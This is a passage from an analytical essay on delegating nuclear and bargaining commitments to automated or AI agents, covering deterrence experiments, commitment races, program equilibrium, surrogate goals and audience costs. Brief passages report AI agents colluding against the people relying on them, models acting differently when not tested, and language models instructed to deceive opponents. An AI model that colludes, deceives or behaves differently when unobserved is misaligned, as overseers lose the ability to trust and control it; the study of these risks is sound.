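Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to retaliate for an attack on the homeland. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about a different use. Russia might invade Estonia and announce that an automated system will launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is hard to believe from a human leader, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation and worldwide condemnation. A computer does not weigh those consequences unless somebody programs it to. In the paper's survey experiments, an automated threat made British respondents somewhat more willing to abandon Estonia.

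Scholars who doubt that nuclear blackmail works generally argue that states do not believe offensive threats. This disbelief protects victims of aggression, since threats to defend a homeland are easier to believe. Automation would weaken that protection, as the earlier example of the province suggests.

It would also be hard to ban only the aggressive version. A machine that defends a homeland and one that defends conquered territory could have the same sensors, missiles and code, and differ only in where the border is on their maps. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a treaty banning all automated launches, but concede that verifying it might be impossible. They also note that leaders dislike giving up control and would have reason to bluff about having done so.

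### Threats compared with restraint

If a rival believes a threat and behaves, the state never has to carry out the punishment, so a threat burdens the state only when it fails. A promise of restraint burdens the state when it succeeds, because once the rival believes it and relaxes, the state has to go on forgoing whatever it could have gained by attacking.

The two kinds of agent also make different mistakes.

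| | Agent that refuses | Agent that retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| The rival believes the pledge and responds as hoped | The state gives up the gains of attacking | The state does nothing |
| The rival does not respond as hoped | The state stays restrained and gets little for it | The agent carries out the punishment |
| The agent sees a trigger that is not there | It refuses an action that the promise allows | It punishes a rival that did nothing |
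| The agent misses a real trigger | It carries out a forbidden attack if ordered to | It fails to punish |

A retaliating agent does its worst damage when it responds to a false trigger, which requires no human decision. A refusing agent does its worst damage when it misses a real trigger, but only if someone has ordered an attack or the agent goes beyond its orders. People can usually correct a mistaken refusal the next day, but they can't undo a missile strike that has destroyed a city.

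If a mistaken launch would be about as bad as a real nuclear attack, automated retaliation reduces the expected harm only if the agent lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than its own yearly chance of firing in error. Suppose the chance of attack is 0.1% a year, and an agent halves it but misfires once in a thousand years on average. That agent makes nuclear war more likely, because it removes 0.05 percentage points of yearly risk and adds 0.1.

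### Two cases that blur the distinction

A rival might fear an automatic missile defence system more than an automatic threat, even though the system never attacks anyone. Its errors resemble those of a refusing agent. If it misses a real attack, the state is no worse off than it would be without the system, and if it fires at nothing, it usually just wastes an interceptor. But the system protects the state much better from retaliation than from a surprise attack. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the state has 50 interceptors, each of which stops a warhead nine times in ten. If the rival attacks first, about 155 warheads get through. If the state attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 20 left to fire back, and about two get through.

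The rival therefore has to consider what the agent makes possible when it works, as well as what happens when it makes a mistake. The state could program the interceptors to shut down if it launched first, much like the automatic degradation that Patell and Guest describe, but the rival would also have to trust that they would shut down.

The other case is a refusal that does irreversible harm. Suppose a state promises its rival that it will send no weapons to an ally if the ally starts a war, and an AI agent controls the shipments. The rival stages an incident that makes the ally appear to have fired first. The agent refuses to ship anything, and the ally falls in ten days.

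The harm in such cases depends on how much time the state has to correct the mistake. If it would discover the deception in five days, the refusal does limited damage to an ally with two months of ammunition but may be fatal to one with a week's supply. The state could keep another way of sending weapons, but the rival would then have less reason to believe the promise.

The opposite pledge, to retaliate automatically for any attack on the ally, also has problems. Kahn warned that allies would not welcome a threat to wage general war on their behalf even over minor provocations, because a credible threat would be too dangerous to live with and they could not rely on one that was not credible.

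### Kavka's paradox

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) considers a case where a state can prevent a terrible attack only by committing itself to a retaliation that would kill millions of innocent people and do no good once the attack had happened. Carrying out the retaliation would be wrong, but Kavka concluded that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so may prevent the attack, and then nobody ever acts on the intention. This contradicts the common view that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka also saw that a good person might be unable to form the intention, knowing that they would not go through with it, and so could have a moral reason to become a worse person.

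A retaliating agent avoids that last difficulty, because nobody has to hold the intention or corrupt themselves. The government makes a single decision, to switch the agent on, and anything the agent does later follows from it. But a leader who intends to retaliate can still relent after the attack, which gives the people of the other country a chance of survival. An agent that cannot be stopped removes that chance, so activating it looks more like setting a trap than forming a bad intention.

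For someone who judges only by the number of deaths, whether to activate the agent depends on how much it reduces the chance of attack and how likely it is to retaliate by mistake. Suppose an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation another 50 million. Without the agent, the chance of attack is 2% and the government would not retaliate, so expected deaths are 1 million. With the agent, the chance of attack falls to 0.5% and expected deaths to 500,000. If a false trigger would also lead to 100 million deaths, activating the agent reduces expected deaths only if the chance of a false trigger is below 0.5%. If ordinary forces that would retaliate had already cut the chance of attack to 0.6%, the chance of a false trigger would have to be below 0.1%.

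Many people would reject this reasoning. Without the agent, all the expected deaths are among the state's own citizens, but with it, half are in the other country, among people who mostly had no say in the attack. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people will not accept an agent built to do so, however many lives it is likely to save.

A government that accepted Kavka's conclusion but dreaded carrying out the retaliation would be tempted to bluff by presenting an agent secretly designed never to fire. A good enough inspection would expose the bluff, so the more a state can prove about its agent, the harder it is to make a threat it doesn't mean. Promises of restraint rarely raise this problem, because refusing to attack is usually as right when the time comes as when the state made the promise.

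## When both states precommit

The cases so far have involved only one state with a precommitted agent. Its rival can often build one too, and both states can then end up worse off, even though either would benefit from being the only one with an agent.

In the game of chicken described earlier, a driver gets +1 for standing firm against one who yields, −1 for yielding to one who stands firm, and −10 for a collision. Suppose two states each decide whether to install an agent that never yields. Neither knows the other's decision when making its own, but both see the result before they play. If only one state has installed an agent, the other yields. If both have, they collide. If neither has, they play the ordinary game, in which each has an expected payoff of −0.1.

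If the rival installs an agent with probability q, installing one is worth 1 − 11q and not installing one is worth −0.1 − 0.9q. These are equal when q is about 0.109, so in the symmetric equilibrium each state installs its agent about 11% of the time. Both states have agents and collide in 1.2% of cases, and in another 0.8% neither has one but both stand firm. Collisions therefore rise from 1% to about 2%, and each state's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

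Both states would be better off if nobody could build such an agent. But a state that expects its rival not to install one gains 1.1 by installing its own.

### The race to move first

If one state visibly installs its agent first, the other does best to yield, as in a game of chicken when one driver throws out the steering wheel. Both states therefore want to be first.

This gives states a reason to install agents that are not ready. Suppose haste leaves an agent with a 20% chance of causing a collision even when the other side yields. Installing it first is worth −1.2, much worse than the −0.1 each state expects when there are no agents. But a state whose rival installs an equally flawed agent first expects −2.8. A state therefore does better to install its own agent immediately if it thinks there is more than a 41% chance that its rival is about to install one. Like Fearon's gunslingers,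 two states that would both prefer to leave the technology alone can each install it out of fear of the other.

Inspection takes time, which makes the race more dangerous. If a state needs a month to confirm what its rival has installed, two states that install their agents less than a month apart have in effect moved at the same time, and neither has had the chance to yield.

### Incompatible demands

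Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining, where each side can commit itself to a demand and the two demands may add up to more than there is to share. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, how much each bargainer would lose by backing down is private information. Talks can break down in this model, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) explains that every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown when a large loss from backing down is unlikely. This is likely because a tough demand is worth the risk against someone who can probably retreat. Both sides then make tough demands, and occasionally neither can retreat. A rival may therefore be tempted to test an agent that its government can probably still override.

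Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, each bargainer can try to bind itself at a small cost, and the attempt succeeds with some probability. If attempts sometimes fail, only one outcome remains after the players rule out strategies that are never worth choosing: both sides try to bind themselves, and talks break down whenever both succeed. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, talks fail 81% of the time, and more reliable commitment devices would raise that rate.

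The result depends on how bad a breakdown would be. In the economists' model, a side facing a demand for the whole prize gets nothing whether it accepts or the talks fail, so it might as well try to bind itself too. War is usually much worse than giving in, which is why states in the game of chicken install their agents only 11% of the time. The economists' model therefore fits a trade dispute better than a nuclear crisis.

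Commitments that wear off do not solve the problem. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) found that the two sides fight a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will be free to concede first. Dutta (2024) is more optimistic. In his model, a moderate demand weakens the opponent's commitment because it leaves the opponent more room to back down. As the penalty for conceding becomes extremely large, the equilibria that the two sides would not want to renegotiate converge on a single efficient split. A state that wants its rival to yield may therefore do better with an agent that makes moderate demands.

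Adding parties makes agreement harder if all of them must consent. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any offer below a certain threshold. An inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity, while every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. States usually cannot outvote one another on security, so the unanimity result is the relevant one.

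### Commitment races between AI systems

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this logic to future AI systems. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and it threatens anyone it expects to give in. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other. By "first" he meant that the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own, and so has to adapt to it, regardless of which agent committed earlier in time.

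Two agents can end up in disastrous conflict even if neither is greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but they use different formulas to decide what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

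Suppose states A and B share 100 units of river water and A can use at most 60. The Nash bargaining solution gives each state 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, since each then has 62.5% of its maximum. If A's agent punishes B whenever A gets less than 50, and B's agent punishes A whenever B gets less than 62.5, the states would need 112.5 units to avoid a fight, but they have only 100.

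One objection is that capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replied that each agent has an incentive to commit before it has thought the matter through, because an agent that waits may learn of the other's commitment and have to submit. Another objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight costly battles over them. He answered that an AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, and that others might find this commitment easier to believe than a person's. He was not certain that the problem would be serious. His argument is weaker for agents that care about history, because others gain little by rushing to commit if the agent they face resists anyone who does so.

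Other writers think an agent could discourage unfair demands by accepting them only some of the time. In the water example, A's agent could accept B's demand for 62.5 units just under 80% of the time, so that B would expect to get no more than the 50 units A considers fair. But this works only if B knows about the policy before fixing its demand. Otherwise, two states that each want a fair split would still end up in conflict about one time in five.

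Another proposal is to require a delay between announcing a commitment and making it binding, so that each state can withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's. States could write this into a treaty, though each might then wait for the other to withdraw.

A state can also protect itself by refusing to learn what its rival has committed to. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent may close the channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, to show that those commitments cannot influence it. A state would do this by declining an invitation to inspect its rival's agent. A driver in chicken gains nothing by disabling the steering in secret, so the argument for delegation holds only if the rival is willing as well as able to look. If both states refuse, neither will know when it should yield.

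DiGiovanni's model also allows a partial commitment, in which an agent fixes only the minimum it will accept and decides the rest after learning more. If two states each bind their agents never to accept less than 40 of the 100 units, they still have 20 to bargain over.

### Programs that read each other

Instead of an agent that never yields, a state could install one whose policy depends on what the other side has installed. Suppose each state installs a program that yields if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise stands firm. Both programs then yield, and each state gets 0. A state that installs anything else faces a program that stands firm, so it gets at most −1. Neither state gains by switching, so the arrangement is stable, and it is better for both than any of the symmetric outcomes above.

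Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, in which each player chooses a program that can read the other's program before acting. This can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If both choose a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

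Conditional programs can support far too many outcomes. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a commitment folk theorem in 2010. Such theorems show that, with suitable conditional commitments, players can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In chicken, a driver can guarantee at least −1 by yielding, so the possible equilibrium outcomes include +1 for A and −1 for B, the reverse, and 0 for both. They also include −1 for both, which results if both programs deliberately collide 10% of the time and punish anyone who submits a different program.

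The theorem does not help states choose among these outcomes. If A's program requires B to yield and B's requires A to yield, each program treats the other as a deviation and the states end up in conflict. To avoid this, the states would have to agree on the programs' text first, which is the original bargaining problem.

Matching exact copies is also brittle, since changing a single line makes a program count as different even if it behaves the same. A more flexible design, DupocBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects if it finds none within a set length. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026)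 has since put this kind of result into a form that a computer can check.

These results assume that each side can read the other's complete program, which Duclaux and colleagues call a strong assumption. Each state would have to hand over its agent's full code and prove that this code actually controls the weapons. Proofs would also be out of reach for most trained models. Leskelä doubts that such systems will be able to read one another and suggests that states could rely on intermediaries instead. A third system could vouch for each side's system to the other if it resembles A's closely enough to understand it and has a long shared history with B's. A third country that both states trust could do the same.

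When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents in prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They warn that this could also lead AI agents that are supposed to check one another to cooperate against the people relying on them. Two states that let their agents read each other would face the same risk.

Another arrangement doesn't require the states to read each other's programs. One mechanism tested in *CoopEval* (2026) lets players delegate their move to a mediator, which acts according to how many players have delegated. In chicken, a mediator could yield for both drivers if both delegated, and stand firm for a driver who delegated if the other didn't. The states would only need to see who had delegated, but they would have to trust a single system with both sides' decisions.

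### Experiments with language models as readers

Reading arbitrary programs has proved difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which each program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every identifier was scrambled. Newer models may do better, but these programs came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool an inspector. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict, which matters for any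 threat that leaves something to chance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each copy revised its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

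The researchers also used the payoffs to work out which type would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both. Reading each other's code made it possible for the agents to cooperate but did not ensure that they would.

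Glass used plain language instead of code. Each of nine players was a short document saying when it would share a sum of money with another player and when it would keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the first one's rule. Rules that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters scored best, while always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. The payoffs favoured this result, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

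Two of the cooperative rules nevertheless took from each other. One did not share with players who were generous to exploiters, and the other did not share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Each punished what it classed as bad behaviour, much like the two agents dividing the river.

Policies written in plain language are closer to what states publish, and they tolerate differences in wording that would stop a copy-only program from cooperating. But in Glass's game the document was the policy, whereas a state's published document might not match what its agent does. His results do not address how a rival would detect a mismatch.

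### Keeping the dispute but softening the collision

States that cannot agree on who should yield might still agree to make a collision less harmful. Doing this carelessly backfires, because drivers in a game of chicken stand firm more often when a collision is less severe. If each driver's payoff from a collision is −2 instead of −10, their expected payoff from the game falls from −0.1 to −0.5.

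In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this called a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every side at least as well off however the original dispute would have gone. It relies on delegates whose goals differ from their principals'. In chicken, each state would build an agent that treats the milder collision as if it still cost 10. The agents would each stand firm 10% of the time and collide 1% of the time, as before, but each collision would cost only 2. Each state's expected payoff would rise from −0.1 to −0.02.

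Two states that each expect the other to back down will both refuse a fair coin toss to decide who yields. They can still both agree to make a collision less harmful, because that doesn't require them to agree on who would have won. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops this way of comparing games, which doesn't require predicting how people will play them.

But each state would be tempted to cheat. If A secretly built an agent that used the collision's true loss, which is only 2, that agent would always stand firm. Against an honest agent from B, A's expected payoff would then be 0.7 and B's would be −1.1. B therefore has to inspect how A's agent weighs losses, which is harder than inspecting a list of forbidden targets. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that need only commitments the other side can verify afterwards. Those are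 easier to inspect, but in a military dispute the check might come too late.

The method also assumes that agents will play a disguised version of a game the same way they would play the original. This is doubtful for current language models, because Touchent found that the language of a prompt could change whether a model launched a nuclear strike.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use tokens to construct such a game. The players first commit to real actions that depend on which tokens are played, then choose tokens, which have no effect of their own. In the paper's example, a collision gives each player a payoff of -9, and one player has an extra option to concede, which yields a larger total payoff but which it would never choose on its own. If both play the token for standing firm, they actually collide only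 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. If only one does, the result can include a side payment. Every payoff becomes half its old value plus 2.5, so the incentives stay the same and both players gain.

The method with side payments finds no improvement when every outcome except a collision has the same total payoff, as in the chicken game used here. Where improvements exist, there can be several that favour different players, so the two sides may have to bargain over which to adopt. States would also have to be able to make binding payments to each other, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

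*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. The programs start from their original demands and, if these would lead to a wasteful clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. A state that expects this switch may be tempted to demand more from the start, so its rival would want evidence that it had not raised its demands.

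### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same approach to threats. The principal gives its agent an extra goal that nobody really cares about, so that rivals can threaten that goal instead of something valuable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it under the name "surrogate goal" in 2017.

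*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob's agent is built to respond to a threat to burn $100 just as it would to the threat of advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

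A state could try to divert threats from a working satellite by building an agent that would concede as much to save an empty, worthless one. The rival would have to believe the agent would do this, or it would keep threatening the working satellite. Proving it might mean letting the rival test how readily the agent gives in, which would also help the rival plan a threat. If the agent conceded, the government would have to explain to voters why it had made a real concession to protect a worthless satellite.

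Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Telling the model to treat both threats alike worked much less well than giving it extra training or splitting the task into three separate prompts. The first prompt had the model detect the threat to burn money, the second had it translate that threat into the ordinary one, and the third had it respond to the translation alone. Using separate prompts also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

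They separated the steps partly because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. A government in a crisis would have the same knowledge, so the arrangement works only if the government cannot override its agent.

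## Credibility compared with audience costs, reputation and costly signals

Rivals believed many of the threats and promises that governments made before they had computers. The second premise in the case for delegation is that the older ways of making commitments credible would not convince the rival. Whether that is true depends on how credible a government can already make its commitments by spending money, putting its leaders' careers at risk or relying on its record.

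### Tying hands and sunk costs

A government's statement that it will fight is a poor signal on its own, because a government that would back down has the same reason to make it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by making it more damaging to break a commitment later, usually through a public threat that would embarrass them if they dropped it. They sink costs by immediately spending money they cannot get back whatever happens next, for instance to mobilise troops.

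The numbers below come from an example in Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, multiplied by ten. A state holds a province that a rival wants. The province is worth 30 to a resolved state and 8 to an unresolved one, and the rival doesn't know which kind of state it faces. A war would cost the state 15, and the state would win 60% of the time. Fighting is therefore worth 3 to a resolved state (0.6 × 30 − 15) and −10.2 to an unresolved one (0.6 × 8 − 15), while giving up the province is worth 0. A third of rivals would attack even if they were certain that the state would fight, and all of them would attack if they were certain that it would not.

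Suppose a resolved state tries to prove that it is resolved by sinking a cost. An unresolved state that copied the signal would keep the province two thirds of the time, which is worth about 5.3 to it. The signal therefore works only if it costs at least that much. The resolved state bears this cost every time, even when no rival would have attacked.

Now suppose the state can arrange to lose 10.2 or more if a rival attacks and it backs down. An unresolved state would then rather fight than retreat, so rivals have to treat it as resolved. It would choose to bind itself this way because its average payoff would be 1.9, compared with zero if it didn't. It keeps the province two thirds of the time, but the rest of the time it fights a war over a province it would have been better off giving up. Neither kind of state ever incurs the penalty. Fearon similarly concluded that, in general, tying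 hands gives leaders a better average result than sinking costs but can lock them into fighting.

Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but they sometimes do in Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005). That paper points out that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands. The state pays for the mobilisation whether or not it fights, and its better chance of winning a war makes it more willing to fight one.

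A precommitted threat is an extreme way of tying hands, because it removes the option of backing down instead of penalizing it. Activating the agent also exposes the state to the risk of a misfire, whatever the rival does. This risk resembles what Patell and Guest call installment costs, which fall due in the future however the state behaves, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. A rival that saw a government accept a yearly risk of accidental war might conclude that it cared a great deal about the dispute or that it was reckless, and either conclusion would make the threat more frightening.

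Sunk costs are much less useful for promises of restraint than for threats. As with the escrow deposit, an aggressive state would pay as readily as a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war, so the payment does not help a rival tell them apart. A refusing agent does not need to reveal which kind of state it serves, because it changes what the state can do later. An agent therefore adds more to the older signals for promises than for threats.

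### What a good record is worth

According to Patell and Guest, a reputation supports a commitment in two ways. Rivals may believe a state or official that has kept its word before. They may also expect a state with a good reputation to keep its word to protect that reputation, which then serves as collateral, much like an audience cost.

A record is most informative when past cases resemble the present one. If a government has honoured its trade agreements for fifty years, we still know little about whether it would retaliate after losing its capital, or how it would behave if it dominated the world. An agent can acquire a sort of record much faster, since inspectors could run it on thousands of invented crises in a day. But the experiments with language models showed that an agent that recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

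Reputation seems to help make ordinary alliance commitments credible. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) found that countries with a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were less likely to become targets in violent military disputes. By signing such a pact, the protector publicly stakes its reputation without delegating any decision to an AI agent. The finding may overstate the pact's own effect, because nuclear powers choose which countries to protect, but it is a reason to doubt that allies always need a stronger guarantee.

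### Whether audience costs are large enough

If leaders reliably suffered serious consequences for breaking their word, they would have little need for an AI agent to bind them. Much of the evidence that they suffer some consequences comes from experiments, such as Michael Tomz's in 2007. According to *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), citizens in many of these studies disapproved of a leader who backed down in a crisis.

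Historical evidence is harder to interpret because leaders who expect severe penalties for backing down avoid threats they might have to drop, so the largest penalties seldom appear in the record. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang, 2015) uses a statistical model to estimate both the costs leaders incurred and those they avoided. It finds audience costs under various types of government. They are larger in democracies, where they can be high enough to make war preferable to a concession. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall, partly because they discourage opponents from starting disputes.

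Sawada and colleagues accept that audience costs exist, but think there is much weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to bind a leader. The sceptics they cite include Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, whose 2011 article put the cost of empty threats at "a penny, not a pound", and Marc Trachtenberg, who published a historical analysis in 2012. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Audience cost*, what appears to be Trachtenberg's study examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs. The debate continued in 2026, when Hiroyuki Hoshiro reviewed thirty years of the theory and Shiping Tang published a quasi-meta-analysis of the case studies.

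The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a public can disapprove of a leader who backs down without disapproving enough to make war the better choice. Some of that disapproval may also be for making a belligerent threat in the first place, a penalty that *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separated from the penalty for inconsistency.

In the province example, the penalty's effect on the state's payoff depends on its size. Suppose the state is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. With no signal, its average payoff is 4.8. If it can stake a penalty of at most 1.8, both kinds of state stake it, rivals learn nothing, and the unresolved state sometimes incurs the penalty. The average payoff falls to 4.1, so a weak audience cost is worse than none. With a maximum penalty of 6, unresolved states bluff 22% of the time, rivals call the bluff more often than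 not, and the average payoff is 7.3. Bluffing stops only if the penalty is at least 10.2.

The penalty also depends on how explicit the threat is. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found in survey experiments that Americans punished leaders who failed to carry out explicit nuclear threats, but not those who failed to carry out vague ones. Leaders have usually preferred vague threats because these leave more room to retreat.

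Promises of restraint also carry audience costs, although probably smaller ones. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found that the public punishes leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it, but less severely than leaders who make a threat and then back down. The power shift problem weakens this penalty further.

A penalty for backing down, like a disabled steering wheel in a game of chicken, works only if the rival knows about it. Takei and colleagues point out that most experiments have surveyed citizens of the state making the threat, whereas deterrence depends on whether people in the target country recognise the penalty.

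### Experiments with an automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz compared automated nuclear threats with human ones in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

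In the human version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human version. They were also less willing to cross it, with about 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% in the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing the line, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend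 Estonia or because some respondents thought Putin was bluffing.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make Britons feel more threatened, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to disarm, all of which would harm Russia. It had no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that the human threat had already alarmed people so much that there was little room for a further increase.

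Automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, without NATO crossing the line, by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear could help Russia by encouraging NATO to back down. But respondents thought automation raised the chance of Russian nuclear use by about the same amount whether or not NATO complied, so by their own estimates it gave NATO no extra reason to hold back. They may have been more reluctant to fight because the whole situation seemed more frightening.

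The second study, in February 2024, repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. It left out the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and the matching sentence in the human version. Respondents still found automated threats more credible. They were again less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

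The third study surveyed 117 British MPs in October 2024. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat. Yet the MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% in both versions, and they did not think automation made an accident more likely.

This result fits poorly with the theory that states gain from automation by becoming more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a new technology that nobody can bargain with, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. In either case, the machine changed the MPs' choice without making the threat more believable. With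 so few MPs, the nine-point difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compared explicit threats with a vague warning from Putin, which all 800 respondents in the first study read first. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A leader can therefore gain a good deal from an explicit threat without an automated system.

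All three studies took place in one country. Poles or Estonians might answer differently, and *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* notes that researchers in this field seldom repeat their experiments across several countries. The more serious limitation is that Schwartz and Horowitz assumed the hardest step, which is establishing that the automated system is on. They told every respondent who read about the system that Western intelligence had confirmed this. They did so to compare strong versions of both threats, and left the effect of doubt to future research.

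### Leaders who want a way out

A real rival would first ask whether any government would switch on such a system. In *Untied Hands* (2025), the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that states do not tie their hands to make their threats more effective, because they would rather keep the freedom to stay out of an undesirable war. He therefore expects that states will not let computers decide to start wars.

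Reiter reexamines several standard Cold War examples. The United States and the Soviet Union always included flexible language in their alliance treaties so that they could stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He also argues that the small American garrison in Berlin was not meant as a tripwire. Alliances did help pull the United States into Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, but he treats this as an exception. He adds that crises almost never escalate into wars that nobody wanted, which would mean that leaders usually keep control.

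In his opening chapter, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter does not dispute Schelling's logic and accepts that a computer could solve the credibility problem, because it would carry out even suicidal or genocidal actions. But he objects that leaders care more about avoiding the wrong war than about being believed. Kahn had expected much the same of most governments when he considered the doomsday machine.

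If Reiter is right, Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding weakens the second premise even more. Countries with a nuclear-armed protector seem to have been safer even though the treaties left the protector a way out. A state that can already deter attacks on its allies with a flexible promise would gain little by making that promise inflexible.

Leaders may have rejected earlier machines because they could not follow complicated rules, so past reluctance to delegate is not conclusive evidence about the future. Governments also differ in how reluctant they are. The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, though it left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

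Reiter's argument also applies less strongly to promises of restraint. Leaders dislike binding themselves to fight because they might be dragged into a war, and an agent that refuses to attack cannot drag them into one. They may still object to losing an option they might want in an emergency.

### Is the claim to have an agent just more talk?

Leaders who dislike being bound could announce an agent and not switch it on. Such an announcement requires almost no sacrifice, so it has the same weakness as any other statement that is easy to make. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their argument works only if the target thinks there is some chance that the system is real and active. They suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that audience costs apply, or sending private messages to the target. Only the demonstration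 is specific to a machine, and it would prove that the system works but not that it is switched on.

A claim about an agent has one advantage over an ordinary threat. Spies or inspectors can look for evidence of an active agent because it already exists, but they cannot inspect a decision that a leader has not yet made.

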